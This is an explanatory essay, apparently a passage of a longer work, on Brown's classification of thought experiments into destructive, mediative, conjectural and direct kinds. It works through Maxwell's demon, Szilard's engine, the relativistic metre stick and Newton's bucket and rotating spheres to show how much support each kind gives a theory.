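# When thought experiments establish a theory and when they only make one plausible: Brown's three kinds, applied to science and to AI risk

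## What a thought experiment is, and the ways it can support a theory

A thought experiment is an imagined situation that someone works through to learn about its subject. Galileo used one to argue about falling bodies, Einstein used several in his work on relativity, and philosophers use them to argue about knowledge, minds and abortion. The practice goes back at least to the ancient Greeks, who used it to support a claim, to attack one, or to persuade a listener to suspend judgement. According to Stuart, Fehige and Brown (2018), in *Thought Experiments*, the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted introduced the term to philosophy in 1811, philosophers paid the subject little attention before the 1980s, and they still have no standard definition of it.

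In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, James Robert Brown says that a thought experiment typically involves something close to experience, in which the thinker pictures a situation and "sees" something happen in it. Idealisation alone does not make something a thought experiment. A physicist who calculates how a block slides down a frictionless plane idealises a good deal, but she may only be calculating. Brown also doubts that a thought experiment must be impossible to carry out in reality. He thinks what matters is whether thinking can deliver the result, even if a laboratory could deliver it too.

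Thought experiments are puzzling because nobody observes anything new while doing them. The philosopher of science John Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, notes that people expect thought experiments to inform them about the physical world, and asks, "From where can this information come?" How, then, can an imagined case support a theory, and how strongly? Arguments about the risks of advanced AI raise the same question, since many of them begin with an imagined agent.

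Thomas Grundmann, in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments*, describes a hiker who wants to jump across a small river. She pictures the jump and judges whether she would make it. She could do this at home and, if her imagination is reliable, still learn something about the world, because past experience has shaped the way she imagines. So imagining a case can at least let a thinker use what she already has, including experience she has never put into words. Philosophers dispute whether it can ever do more. Brown holds that a few thought experiments yield knowledge of nature that does not rest on the senses, while Norton holds that all of them are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. We can ask how much support a particular case gives without first settling that dispute.

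### Background, phenomenon, result

Brown distinguishes three parts of a thought experiment. The background is the theory and assumptions the thinker brings to it. The phenomenon is what happens in the imagined situation. The result is the conclusion the thinker draws.

An early example comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who wanted to prove that space is infinite. Suppose the universe has an edge, and someone standing there throws a spear outwards. If the spear flies on, there is space beyond the supposed edge. If it bounces back, whatever stopped it takes up space beyond the supposed edge. Either way the universe has no edge, so Lucretius concluded that space is infinite.

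The background contains no developed theory of space, only everyday assumptions, such as that a spear keeps going unless something stops it and that whatever stops it must be somewhere. The phenomenon is that the spear flies on or bounces back. The argument reaches its result in two steps. It infers from the phenomenon that space has no edge, and then from the lack of an edge that space is infinite, but the second inference fails.

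A space can be finite and still have no edge. Brown and Yiftach Fehige's *Thought Experiments* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996, last revised 2023) illustrates this with a circle. A circle of radius *r* has a length of 2π*r*, and no two points on it are more than π*r* apart, measured along the curve. Yet an ant walking along it never reaches an end. The surface of a ball is also finite and has no edge, and mathematicians can describe a three-dimensional space with a finite volume and no edge where a spear-thrower could stand. The universe might have that shape. The spear thought experiment therefore supports the claim that space is unbounded, meaning that it has no edge, but leaves open whether space is infinite.

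Lucretius's readers could hardly have caught the mistake, because they had no concept of a finite space without an edge. Adding the premise that whatever is finite has an edge would make the argument valid, but that premise is false. Imagining the spear doesn't reveal this, so a person can imagine the scene correctly, agree with everyone else about what would happen, and still draw an unsupported conclusion.

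With other thought experiments, the dispute starts earlier, over the phenomenon itself. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows everything that physics and neuroscience could teach about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. Jackson thought that she learns what seeing red is like when she first sees a red tomato, and he concluded that the physical facts cannot be all the facts. In Daniel Dennett's version, someone shows Mary a bright blue banana, and she objects at once that this is a trick, since bananas are yellow. Her complete physical knowledge already lets her recognise the colour, so she learns nothing.

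Dennett denied that Mary learns anything, rather than disputing the step from her learning something to Jackson's conclusion. Brown calls this kind of reply, which denies the phenomenon in another thought experiment, a counter thought experiment. It does not have to be very plausible. Brown and Fehige compare it to a defence lawyer's alternative account of the evidence, which only has to raise a reasonable doubt. This low standard matters most when the phenomenon is itself the striking claim.

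### Destructive and constructive thought experiments

Brown mainly divides thought experiments into destructive ones, which undermine a theory, and constructive ones, which support one. Darrell Rowbottom's *Intuitions in Science* quotes Brown as saying that a destructive thought experiment "destroys or at least presents serious problems for a theory".

Some destructive thought experiments derive a contradiction from the theory itself, so nobody can go on holding the theory as it stands. Others only show that the theory conflicts with something else people believe. Schrödinger's cat is an example of the second kind. In 1935 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a steel chamber with a Geiger counter and a speck of radioactive material, so small that there is an even chance that one atom decays within an hour. If an atom decays, the counter releases a hammer that breaks a flask of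 acid, and the fumes kill the cat.

Quantum theory describes the contents of the chamber by a wave function, a mathematical object that physicists use to calculate the probabilities of what they will observe. Until someone looks, the atoms are in a superposition, a weighted sum of "decayed" and "not decayed". Because the apparatus kills the cat if an atom decays, the wave function of the whole chamber after an hour is also a sum, with a living cat in one term and a dead cat in the other. Each term has a weight of 1/√2, and the square of that weight is the outcome's probability, one half. Schrödinger described the living and the dead cat in this wave function as "mixed or smeared out in equal parts".

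Schrödinger's cat shows a conflict between quantum theory and the ordinary conviction that a cat is either alive or dead, whether or not anyone has opened the box. It doesn't show a contradiction within the theory itself. Schrödinger thought superpositions were odd in atoms and intolerable in cats. Someone who accepts every step of the thought experiment must do at least one of three things: reject quantum theory, reject the reading of it that Niels Bohr favoured, or give up the conviction about cats. The thought experiment doesn't settle which.

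Refuting one theory also does not by itself supply another. Grundmann's example is a Gettier case, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has often seen his colleague Jones driving a Ford and concludes that someone in his office owns one. Jones has sold the car and now drives a rented one, but another man in the office happens to own a Ford. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, yet most people judge that he does not know it. The case refutes the definition of knowledge as justified true belief without providing a new definition. Brown does recognise a few thought experiments, which he calls Platonic, that refute one theory and directly establish its successor.

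Karl Popper had earlier sorted thought experiments by use. Critical ones count against a theory, heuristic ones illustrate it, and apologetic ones argue in its favour. He approved of the critical use and distrusted the apologetic one, though Brown and Fehige find his case for this view very limited because it deals only with quantum physics. Popper's critical thought experiments match Brown's destructive ones, and Brown's constructive class includes the heuristic and apologetic ones.

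### Mediative, conjectural and direct

The constructive class is therefore mixed, and Brown (2011), in *The Laboratory of the Mind*, divides it further into three kinds. We can tell them apart by whether the thinker starts from a specific, well-articulated background theory and whether people agree about the phenomenon.

| Kind | Background theory at the start? | Agreement on the phenomenon? | What comes out |
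|---|---|---|---|
| Mediative | Yes | Yes, at least among those who hold the theory | A consequence of that theory, drawn out or made easier to accept |
| Conjectural | No | No | A theory that someone proposes in order to explain the phenomenon |
| Direct | No | Yes | A theory |

Isaac Newton's mediative example is a cannon that fires faster and faster shots until one circles the earth, which makes it easy to see how gravity can hold the moon in orbit. His conjectural example is two spheres joined by a taut cord in an otherwise empty universe. The phenomenon is the tension in the cord, which Newton explained by rotation with respect to space itself. Brown's standard example of the direct kind is a chain that the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin imagined draped over a double slope, which leads to a law about weights on inclined planes.

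A thought experiment can rest on assumptions without relying on a background theory. Brown stresses that thought experiments, like real ones, often use background information. On his reading, Stevin assumes that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Brown still counts Stevin's thought experiment as direct, because that assumption is not a worked-out theory of inclined planes from which Stevin could read off the answer. The difference between assumptions and a theory is a matter of degree, and the two questions do not settle how much a thinker can assume before her assumptions amount to a theory. A borderline case can therefore look mediative to one reader and direct to another.

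The table leaves out one combination, a background theory with a phenomenon that people will not accept. Schrödinger's cat roughly fits this description. The theory implies a smeared-out cat, hardly anyone can believe in such a cat, and that disbelief counts against the theory. Working out what a theory implies in an imagined case can therefore help or hurt the theory, depending on whether people accept the result.

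The labels describe what a thought experiment sets out to do, not whether it succeeds. Lucretius's spear counts as direct by the two questions in the table, since he needed no developed theory of space and few people would dispute what the spear does. Yet it fails to establish that space is infinite. Brown and Fehige add that one has to look at the thinker's purpose to tell a thought experiment's type, because other people can rethink the same scene.

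### Three things that "support" can mean

Saying that a thought experiment supports a theory may mean only that it shows what follows from the theory, as in mediative cases. If a theory logically implies a conclusion, the conclusion is at least as probable as the theory, so a person who is 90% confident in the theory should be at least 90% confident in the conclusion. A person who rejects the theory gains no new reason to believe either, and the theory itself gains no evidence. Newton could have reached his conclusion about the moon by calculation, and according to Brown and Fehige, the cannon adds a sense of understanding.

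In conjectural cases, "support" means that the thought experiment makes a theory a good candidate. Brown, as quoted by Rowbottom, says that after establishing the phenomenon "we then hypothesize a theory to explain that phenomenon". We can doubt both whether the phenomenon would occur and whether the theory is the right explanation of it. If someone is 80% sure of the phenomenon and, granting it, 60% sure of the explanation, she should be 48% sure that both are right. Her confidence in the theory should be higher than that only by the chance that the theory is true and the phenomenon false. She can therefore be fairly confident at each step and still have no better than an even chance of being right about the theory, which is too low for belief but may be ample reason to investigate.

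In the strongest sense of support, a thought experiment gives sufficient reason to accept a theory, at least until something counts against it. Direct thought experiments aim at this. Grundmann says they "justify a new theory", and Rowbottom likewise says they both lead to a theory and confirm it. It is easy to mistake a weaker sense for this one, because the verb "show" is used for all three. When a writer shows that a theory has a certain consequence, or that it would explain something remarkable, a reader may conclude that the writer has shown the theory to be true.

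Brown means "establish" tentatively, even for direct cases. He writes that thought experiments can mislead people much as real experiments can, and gives the spear as an example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Fehige write that each of several constructive cases "showed" its conclusion, then remark that "purport to show" might be better, since some of the cases are quite contentious.

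## Mediative thought experiments: drawing a conclusion from a theory already held

Brown thinks a mediative thought experiment can serve the theory it starts from in two ways. It can make a strange consequence of the theory easier to accept, as Maxwell's demon does. It can also help someone derive a consequence she had not noticed, as in Brown's example of a metre stick that slides over a hole.

### Maxwell's demon

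Under the second law of classical thermodynamics, heat never passes from a cold body to a hot one unless something drives it. James Clerk Maxwell held a theory in which heat is the motion of molecules, and the temperature of a gas depends on their average kinetic energy. Nobody could follow every molecule in a gas, so Maxwell described them statistically, by how many move at which speeds. His theory implies that heat almost always flows from hot to cold but has a tiny chance of flowing the other way. Brown and Fehige report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some people thought this consequence absurd and took it to refute the theory.

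Maxwell described his imaginary being in an 1867 letter, quoted at length in Kastner's *Maxwell's Demon* (2026). Two vessels of gas, A and B, share a wall with a small hole in it, and A is the hotter. The being can see every molecule, but it can only open and close a weightless slide over the hole. It waits for a molecule in A that is slower than the average in B, and lets it through to B. Then it waits for a molecule in B that is faster than the average in A, and lets it through to A, keeping the slide shut for all other molecules.

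Suppose the molecules in A have energies of 1, 5, 6 and 8 units, and those in B have 1, 2, 3 and 6. The averages are 5 and 3. The demon lets the 1 in A pass into B and the 6 in B pass into A. Each vessel still holds four molecules and the total energy is still 32 units, but the averages are now 6.25 and 1.75. The hot gas has become hotter and the cold gas colder, and nobody has done any work on either. Maxwell added that we can't do this ourselves, "not being clever enough".

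The story answers the objection by showing that heat would flow from cold to hot if some fast molecules went one way and some slow ones went the other, with no molecule doing anything unusual. If we take the demon away and leave the hole open, the same molecules could pass through by luck, but with many molecules this is extremely rare. For example, the chance that all *n* molecules of a gas are in the left half of their container at a given moment is (1/2)ⁿ, which is one half for a single molecule and about one in a thousand for ten. An ordinary sample of gas contains about 10²⁴ molecules (Norton, *The Worst Thought Experiment*), so nobody will ever see this happen. The consequence that seemed absurd is only very improbable, which is consistent with everything people observe.

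Maxwell's reply therefore doesn't require that a demon could exist, which physicists and philosophers still dispute. Kastner reports that Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker think a demon is compatible with fundamental physics, but argues that quantum uncertainty rules one out. Norton thinks a basic theorem of classical mechanics already rules one out.

The story also gives no new reason to think that heat is the motion of molecules, since every step assumes it. Someone who believed that heat is a fluid could agree that molecules would behave as the story describes and still believe in the fluid. Evidence came later, from observation. In 1905 Einstein explained that the tiny particles seen jiggling in water under a microscope move because water molecules keep hitting them. Whenever the collisions lift a particle, heat in the water turns entirely into work, which, as Norton points out, a standard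 statement of the second law forbids. The statistical theory allows this, so observing it supports that theory, whereas imagining the demon could not.

Not everyone describes Maxwell's purpose as a defence of his theory. According to *Maxwell's demon and impossibility statements* (2022), Maxwell said he wanted to show that the second law is statistical and not a dynamical certainty. Kastner calls the demon an attempted counterexample to the law. El Skaf (2021), in *Probing theoretical statements with thought experiments*, objects more generally that many of the cases Brown classes as mediative are destructive as well as constructive. The demon seems to be both, since it helps the statistical theory and counts against a second law without exceptions. But it counts against the strict law only for people who already accept the statistical theory, so even its destructive use depends on that theory.

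### The metre stick and the hole

Special relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and motion, implies that observers moving relative to each other measure different lengths for the same object. If an object moves past an observer at speed *v*, the observer measures its length along the direction of motion as its length at rest multiplied by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. At 0.6 of the speed of light, this factor is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8.

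Imagine a metre stick sliding at that speed across a table towards a hole one metre wide. An observer at the table measures the stick as 0.8 m long, so for about a billionth of a second the whole stick is over the hole. Gravity is much too weak to pull it through in that time, so suppose something gives the stick a very strong downward push along its whole length at that moment, and it drops through the hole.

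For an observer riding on the stick, the stick is at rest and one metre long, while the table rushes towards her with a hole that measures only 0.8 m, so the stick seems too long to fit. Relativity allows the two observers to disagree about lengths and times, but they must agree on whether the stick ends up under the table.

The mistake is to assume that the stick stays straight for both observers. Observers in relative motion also disagree about which events happen at the same time. At the table, the push acts on every part of the stick at once. For the observer on the stick, the push reaches the front end first and the rear end later, by

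1.25 × 0.6 × 0.8 m / *c* = 0.6 m / *c* ≈ 2 billionths of a second,

where 1.25 is 1/0.8 and 0.8 m is the distance between the two ends as measured at the table. So for her the front end bends down into the hole while the rear end is still above the table. The rest of the stick follows as the hole moves beneath it, and a stick of one metre passes through a hole of 0.8 m by bending.

If special relativity is true, there are no perfectly rigid bodies. A perfectly rigid body would keep its shape however it was pushed, so if something pushed the front of a rigid stick one metre long, the rear would have to respond at the same instant. But in relativity no influence travels faster than light, which takes 3.3 billionths of a second to travel one metre. Until that time has passed, the push can't affect the rear, whether the stick is made of rubber or diamond.

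The usual statement of special relativity does not mention rigid bodies, and a student could know the formula for lengths without realising that it rules them out. The example of the stick and the hole makes the conflict clear, and the theory determines how to resolve it. The reader gains a new belief about what relativity implies. She gains less from Maxwell's demon, because the critics had already noticed the consequence and disliked it.

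### What follows if the theory holds

Both examples justify believing that if the theory is true, so is the consequence. The consequence is therefore at least as probable as the theory, so someone who gives special relativity a probability of 0.6 should give at least 0.6 to the claim that there are no rigid bodies. She may give it more, because the claim could be true even if special relativity is false. If she thinks it would have an even chance of being true in that case, she should give it 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

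The same rule also limits how probable T can be. If C is false, T is false too, so a person who is 90% sure that rigid bodies exist can give special relativity a probability of at most 10%. As with Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment doesn't determine which belief she should change. El Skaf similarly argues that many thought experiments in physics reveal that some of our beliefs are inconsistent, and that someone then proposes a resolution, which remains a hypothesis that needs further investigation. A physicist could accept every step of the metre stick argument and give up relativity to keep rigid bodies. That would be a bad choice because of the evidence for relativity, which doesn't come from the thought experiment.

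Most derivations need assumptions, A, besides the theory, T. The thinker then knows only that the conclusion, C, is at least as probable as T and A both being true. If T has a probability of 0.6, and A has a probability of 0.9 given T, the minimum probability of C falls from 0.6 to 0.54. If A contradicts T, they cannot both be true, so the minimum falls to zero.

Idealisations are assumptions of this sort, and nearly all are false, since no table, for example, is frictionless. An idealisation is harmless if the conclusion would still follow with a more realistic assumption. Adding some friction to the metre stick case would slow the stick slightly but would not make rigid bodies possible. An idealisation undermines the argument when the conclusion depends on it and the theory rules it out.

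### When answering an objection should raise confidence

Although Maxwell's demon adds no evidence for the statistical theory, some of Maxwell's critics would have been right to become more confident in the theory after hearing about the demon. Suppose a critic would be 75% confident in the theory if she set aside the objection about heat flowing from cold to hot, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the objection is sound, in which case the theory is false. Her confidence in the theory should be 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. If the demon convinces her that the objection fails, her confidence should rise to 75%.

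She should not go above 75%, because that figure already reflects everything else she knows. A colleague who never took the objection seriously was already at 75% and should stay there. How much the thought experiment should raise someone's confidence therefore depends on how much the objection had lowered it.

The thought experiment also has to answer the objection, not just make the consequence feel familiar. Maxwell's story does this by tracing the supposedly absurd flow of heat to ordinary movements of molecules. A vivid picture of gas growing hotter on one side, with no account of how, might have made people just as comfortable with the idea, but it would have given them no reason to drop the objection.

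### How the kind fails: Szilard's engine

Once people had seen small particles turn heat into work, they had to ask whether a machine could add up many such events and break the second law on a large scale. The physicist Marian Smoluchowski examined several proposed machines in lectures published in 1912 and 1914. One replaced the demon with a trapdoor on a weak spring. Molecules that hit it from one side push it open and pass through, while molecules from the other side push it shut, so gas should build up there. Smoluchowski pointed out that a door light enough for one molecule to open would have thermal motion of its own, so it would flap and let molecules through in both directions. His argument is mediative and works by applying the statistical theory to every part of the machine.

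In 1929 Leo Szilard asked whether an intelligent being could do better. He imagined a single molecule in a chamber that a large heat bath keeps at a constant temperature *T*. Norton describes the cycle as follows.

1. The operator slides a partition into the middle of the chamber, which traps the molecule in one half.
2. She finds out which half it is in.
3. She attaches a weight to the partition so that it can act as a piston. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, pushes it to the end of the chamber and raises the weight. This does work of *kT* log 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the logarithm is natural, and an equal amount of heat flows in from the bath.
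4. She removes the partition, and the chamber is as it was at the start.

According to the second law, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. A body at temperature *T* that gives up heat *Q* loses entropy *Q*/*T*, so the bath loses *k* log 2, or about 0.69*k*, in each cycle. If nothing else in the cycle creates entropy, the operator can repeat it to reduce total entropy by any amount, which violates the second law.

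Szilard replied that step 2 must create entropy. The second law is not violated if finding out where the molecule is always creates at least *k* log 2 of entropy. But he first calculated this amount by assuming the second law, which Norton and Kastner both call circular as a defence of the law. Szilard also described a measuring device that was supposed to establish the amount independently. According to Norton, later commentators have found its details opaque, and it has played no part in later work.

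Read as a mediative argument, Szilard's reasoning supports the conclusion that if the second law holds, something involved in the cycle must create at least *k* log 2 of entropy. It doesn't follow that the measurement creates it, and later physicists attributed it to a different step. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a computer's memory creates entropy, and Charles Bennett then argued that a demon can measure without creating entropy but must create it when it erases its record of where the molecule was. Norton remarks that no new experimental result prompted this change. We should expect this if the thought experiment fixed only the total entropy created and left open which step creates it.

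Norton has a more basic objection, and calls Szilard's engine "the worst thought experiment" in science. His main complaint is about idealisation. Szilard and his successors assume that inserting the partition, raising the weight and most of the other steps need not create entropy. They treat the partition as massless and frictionless, so that moving it takes no work. But the partition is in the same warm surroundings as the molecule, so it must have thermal motion too. Its average kinetic energy is *kT*/2, whatever its mass *m*, so its typical speed is √(*kT*/*m*), which grows without limit as the mass shrinks. A nearly massless partition would move back and forth very fast, and the operator would have to create entropy to stop it and lock it in place.

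The same holds for the other steps. At the scale of molecules, there is always some chance that a random fluctuation will undo a step. Norton calculates that a step must create at least *k* log *R* of entropy to make the finished state *R* times more probable than the starting state. Even a modest ratio of 20 to 1 requires about 3*k*, more than four times the 0.69*k* that the literature is meant to account for, and every step must create that much again. Szilard briefly considered the piston's motion and suggested imagining a piston so heavy and fast that its fluctuations don't matter. Norton answers that such a piston would be far from equilibrium, whereas a step that creates no entropy has to stay close to it.

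The engine works only because its molecule fluctuates, so it is inconsistent to ignore the fluctuations of everything else. Ignoring them is an idealisation that contradicts the background theory, and the conclusion depends on it. Our confidence in thermal physics therefore sets no minimum for our confidence that information stops the demon. Maxwell also idealises, by giving his slide no mass, but his conclusion doesn't need the slide, because molecules could sort themselves by luck through an open hole.

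Norton also complains that people took a special case to be typical. The 2 in *k* log 2 comes from halving the volume of the chamber, and it happens to equal the number of places where the molecule could be, left or right. Readers concluded from this match that information and entropy must balance in every demon. But nobody can say how much information Smoluchowski's trapdoor gathers, or where it stores a record that it would later have to erase, and it fails anyway. *Variations on a Demonic Theme* (2020) points out that Szilard's paper described three different machines, but only the one-molecule version became famous. Three examples are a broader basis than one, but Norton's objection is that no general theory supports generalizing from them. The metre stick is also a single example, yet its conclusion holds for every stick because the limit on the speed of influences applies to all of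 them.

### Replies to Norton

Much of the published debate has been about Landauer's principle that erasing a memory with *n* possible states creates at least *k* log *n* of entropy. In *Landauer Defended*, Ladyman and Robertson (2013) stood by an earlier proof that if the principle were false, someone could build a machine that violates the second law. Jordan and Manikandan (2019) argued likewise in *In response to "A Hot Mess"*, a letter replying to another of Norton's articles, that Szilard's engine could violate the law if erasure created no entropy. They added that experiments agree with the principle. Norton disputes the best-known claim of experimental confirmation, from 2012.

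The argument from the engine works backwards from the second law, as Szilard's did, and it requires that the steps other than erasure create little or no entropy. If Norton is right that they create several *k* each, the engine would not break the law even if erasure created no entropy.

Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, takes the worry about fluctuations seriously and proves a version of Landauer's principle without assuming that any step is free of entropy costs. Suppose a process takes two distinguishable states to the same final state, and *a* and *b* are the amounts of entropy it creates from each starting point. Myrvold shows that

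e^(−*a*/*k*) + e^(−*b*/*k*) ≤ 1.

If the two amounts of entropy are equal, each is at least *k* log 2. If one is close to zero, the other has to be large. Myrvold also argues that fluctuations do not prevent us from making the unnecessary entropy a process creates as small as we like.

This seems to contradict Norton, but Myrvold and Norton explain in a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (2023), that their results are compatible. Norton counts the entropy created by everything involved in a process, including whatever moves the partition. Myrvold counts only what happens in the system under study and its heat baths, not in the outside machinery that drives the changes. They state that Myrvold has not refuted Norton's result.

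Norton's objection to assuming that there is no other dissipation anywhere in the engine therefore still stands after this exchange. In later work Myrvold agrees with him that the literature is "a bit of a mess", but still thinks that something close to Landauer's principle is right. Myrvold's proof uses statistical mechanics to derive, for a wide class of systems, the kind of general result that Norton found missing behind Szilard's engine. Someone who accepts the proof therefore doesn't have to assume that a chamber with one molecule is typical.

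## Conjectural thought experiments: proposing a theory to explain an imagined phenomenon

In a conjectural thought experiment, the thinker starts with something they suppose would happen and proposes a theory to explain it. Brown's main example in *The Laboratory of the Mind* is Isaac Newton's argument for absolute space in the *Principia*. Newton held that space exists whether or not it contains any bodies, and that every body is either at rest in it or moving through it. His opponents thought that a body can only move relative to other bodies.

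### Newton's bucket

Anyone can hang a bucket half full of water from a rope, twist the rope and let go. The experiment goes through three stages.

1. Before the release, the bucket and the water are at rest relative to each other, and the surface of the water is flat.
2. Just after the release, the bucket is turning but the water has hardly begun to. They are moving relative to each other, and the surface is still flat.
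3. Friction has set the water turning as fast as the bucket. They are again at rest relative to each other, but the water has climbed the sides, so its surface is curved.

In stage 3, the water is ω²*r*²/2*g* higher at the side than in the middle, where ω is the rate of turning in radians per second, *r* is the radius of the bucket and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the bucket has a radius of 15 cm and turns once a second, the difference is about 4.5 cm.

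The water's motion relative to the bucket can't explain why its surface curves, because there is no such motion in stage 1, when the surface is flat, or in stage 3, when it is curved. But in stage 3 the water is turning relative to the room, the earth and the stars, and one of these might be responsible. So we imagine the bucket in an otherwise empty universe, and suppose that the surface would still be flat in stage 1 and curved in stage 3. No other body could then explain the difference. Newton's explanation is that the water is at rest with respect to space itself in stage 1 and rotating with respect to it in stage 3.

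On Brown's reading, Newton postulates absolute space to explain why the water's surface curves, and does not derive it from the curve. Newton's explanation assumes that the difference between the flat and curved surfaces has an explanation, that the explanation is a difference in motion, and that all motion is relative to something. A reader who accepts everything Newton says about the water can still reject one of these assumptions and do without absolute space. The reader had no such freedom with the metre stick, because special relativity settled what would happen.

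### The two spheres

The bucket example runs into difficulty in an empty universe, because without the earth's gravity nothing makes the water lie flat in stage 1. Newton's other example doesn't need gravity. Two spheres, which neither attract nor repel each other, are joined by a cord in otherwise empty space. The cord is taut, yet the spheres stay the same distance apart. A taut cord should pull them together, so something must be keeping them apart. Newton proposes that the spheres are rotating with respect to space, and that their inertia, the tendency of a moving body to carry on in a straight line, balances the pull of the cord.

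If each sphere has mass *m* and their centres are a distance *L* apart, Newton's mechanics gives the tension as *m*ω²*L*/2. For two 1 kg spheres with centres 2 m apart, a tension of one newton means they turn once every 6.3 seconds, and a tension of four newtons means they turn twice as fast. So the tension would be enough to calculate how fast the pair is rotating, even with no other body to measure the rotation against.

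In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, Brown writes, "The thought experiment establishes a phenomenon; the explanation comes later." Critics can therefore object to the explanation or to the phenomenon.

### Granting the tension and explaining it differently

Someone who agrees that the cord would be taut can still argue that absolute space is more than the explanation needs. If absolute space exists, the pair of spheres as a whole is either at rest in it or drifting through it at some steady speed, but steady drifting would make no difference to the cord. Galileo had already made a similar point about a ship. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a passenger who tosses a ball or watches birds fly inside the ship can't tell whether it is in port or sailing over a smooth sea.

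In the twentieth century, mathematicians worked out how to describe a space-time in which there is a real difference between rotating and not rotating, but none between resting and moving steadily. Such a space-time explains the tension as well as Newton's theory does, without requiring an undetectable state of absolute rest. Newton could hardly have considered it, much as Lucretius could not have considered a finite space without an edge.

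A critic could also drop the assumption that all motion is relative to something, and say that the spheres simply rotate, just as they have a certain mass. Some people will feel that this only redescribes the tension. But these alternatives show that absolute space could be the best explanation Newton had and still be wrong.

### Denying the tension

According to Brown, the philosopher George Berkeley and the physicist Ernst Mach denied that the cord would be taut while the spheres kept their distance. They thought it would either be slack or pull the spheres together. They didn't dispute that rotation with respect to absolute space would be the best explanation of the tension if it occurred.

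Newton stipulated both the tension and the constant distance. An author can stipulate any features for an imagined situation, but those features may not be possible together. If only motion relative to other bodies can keep the spheres apart, Newton has described something that could not happen in an empty universe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Mach with a similar reply to the bucket thought experiment. If the bucket stays still and a very thick, massive ring spins around it, the water will climb the sides. On this view, the water's surface curves whenever the water rotates relative to enough other matter. The surface curves in a real spinning bucket because the water rotates relative to the stars, but it would not curve in an empty universe, where the water would have nothing to rotate relative to.

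Mach's view and Newton's therefore predict the same result for every bucket anyone has ever spun, because the rest of the universe was always there. People have seen the water's surface curve with the stars in place, but Newton's argument requires the surface to curve without them too, which no one has seen. Newton extrapolates this phenomenon from a familiar experiment, and Mach extrapolates a different result from the same experiment.

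Mach's own wording in *The Science of Mechanics* was more cautious. He wrote that nobody is competent to say how the experiment would turn out if the sides of the bucket were several leagues thick. Bakshi (2023) treats the way Mach restricts Newton's argument as a puzzle for interpreters. If Mach only meant that we can't tell what would happen, he was not denying Newton's phenomenon, but he was giving a reason to be less sure of it.

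General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, later supported part of Mach's view and part of Newton's. It implies that a massive rotating ring would slightly drag the water inside it, but also allows a single spinning body to bulge in an otherwise empty universe. Physicists accept these results because of the observational evidence for the theory, which Newton's and Mach's thought experiments could not have provided.

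### Counter thought experiments

Mach's reply is a counter thought experiment because it keeps a set-up like Newton's but denies that Newton's phenomenon would occur. Brown discusses such replies in a chapter of *The Laboratory of the Mind* and in a paper, *Counter Thought Experiments* (2007). Dennett's story, in which Mary is not fooled by the blue banana, is also a counter thought experiment, since it denies Jackson's claim that she learns something when she first sees colour.

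Some philosophers accept Jackson's phenomenon, that Mary learns something, but explain it differently. They think she gains an ability, such as being able to imagine red, rather than a new fact. If they are right, the physical facts she already knew could still have been all the facts.

Brown and Fehige find Dennett's version about as plausible as Jackson's, but note that people resist its conclusion more. One reason may be that Mary could spot the trick without having known what blue looks like. She might notice some effect on her nervous system, work out from it that the banana is blue, and still learn what seeing blue is like. Dennett's story counts against Jackson only if it makes it plausible that Mary would learn nothing, and her spotting the trick does not do that.

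### How plausible a counter case has to be

Brown and Fehige's comparison with a defence lawyer suggests that a counter thought experiment can weaken its target without being likely. This works in court because the prosecution has to meet a very high standard. Suppose a juror will convict only if she is at least 95% sure of the defendant's guilt, and she is 97% sure. If an alternative account lowers her confidence to 92%, she will vote to acquit, though she still thinks the defendant is very probably guilty.

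The same small doubt would matter much less if the prosecutor were only asking the police to keep investigating. So a counter case of modest plausibility can defeat the claim that Newton's spheres prove absolute space, but it can't show that absolute space is a bad hypothesis. To show that, it would have to make the phenomenon quite unlikely or be combined with another objection.

A counter case also needs some reason behind it. Anyone can say that the water in Newton's bucket would form a cube, but that gives nobody a reason to lose confidence in Newton. Mach's alternative deserves more weight because it fits everything observed about real buckets. Even then, it should lower a reader's confidence only if she had overlooked the possibility or given it too little weight.

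### What a conjectural thought experiment entitles us to believe

A sound conjectural thought experiment gives us a hypothesis worth taking seriously. The hypothesis is no more secure than the imagined phenomenon it explains, and its security also depends on how well someone has searched for rival explanations.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability of 0.7 that the water would behave as Newton says in an empty universe. If it would, she gives absolute space a probability of 0.6. If it would not, Newton's theory is false, because the theory implies that it would. Her overall probability for the theory should then be

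0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42.

If Mach's counter case lowers her confidence in the phenomenon to 0.4 and changes nothing else, her confidence in the theory falls to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If instead she never hears of Mach but learns about the space-time without absolute rest, and this halves her confidence in Newton's explanation, her confidence in the theory falls to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two objections lower her confidence in the theory by about the same amount, even though the second accepts the phenomenon that the first denies.

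The 0.6 has to allow for explanations nobody has thought of yet, which is hard to judge. Her 0.7 also needs support from outside the theory. If she expects the water to climb only because she already believes in absolute space, she can't use the water as evidence for absolute space.

In *The Laboratory of the Mind*, Brown makes the stronger general claim that the phenomenon is "fairly conclusive evidence for some theory". This could mean only that the phenomenon must have some explanation, which both Newton and someone who prefers the other space-time could accept. If Brown means that the phenomenon nearly establishes one particular theory, the claim is too strong for conjectural thought experiments. Our reader is only 70% sure of the phenomenon, so even if she were 95% sure of absolute space given the phenomenon, she should give absolute space a probability of only about 0.67.

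Brown could reply that he is talking about the step from the phenomenon to the theory. A fingerprint on a gun may be fairly conclusive evidence even if we aren't sure that the witness who reported the fingerprint is reliable. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how much we should believe the theory when the phenomenon is in doubt. Brown says that Newton's thought experiment "establishes" its phenomenon, but he also reports that Berkeley and Mach denied it. His general claim suits direct thought experiments better, because people agree about what would happen in them.

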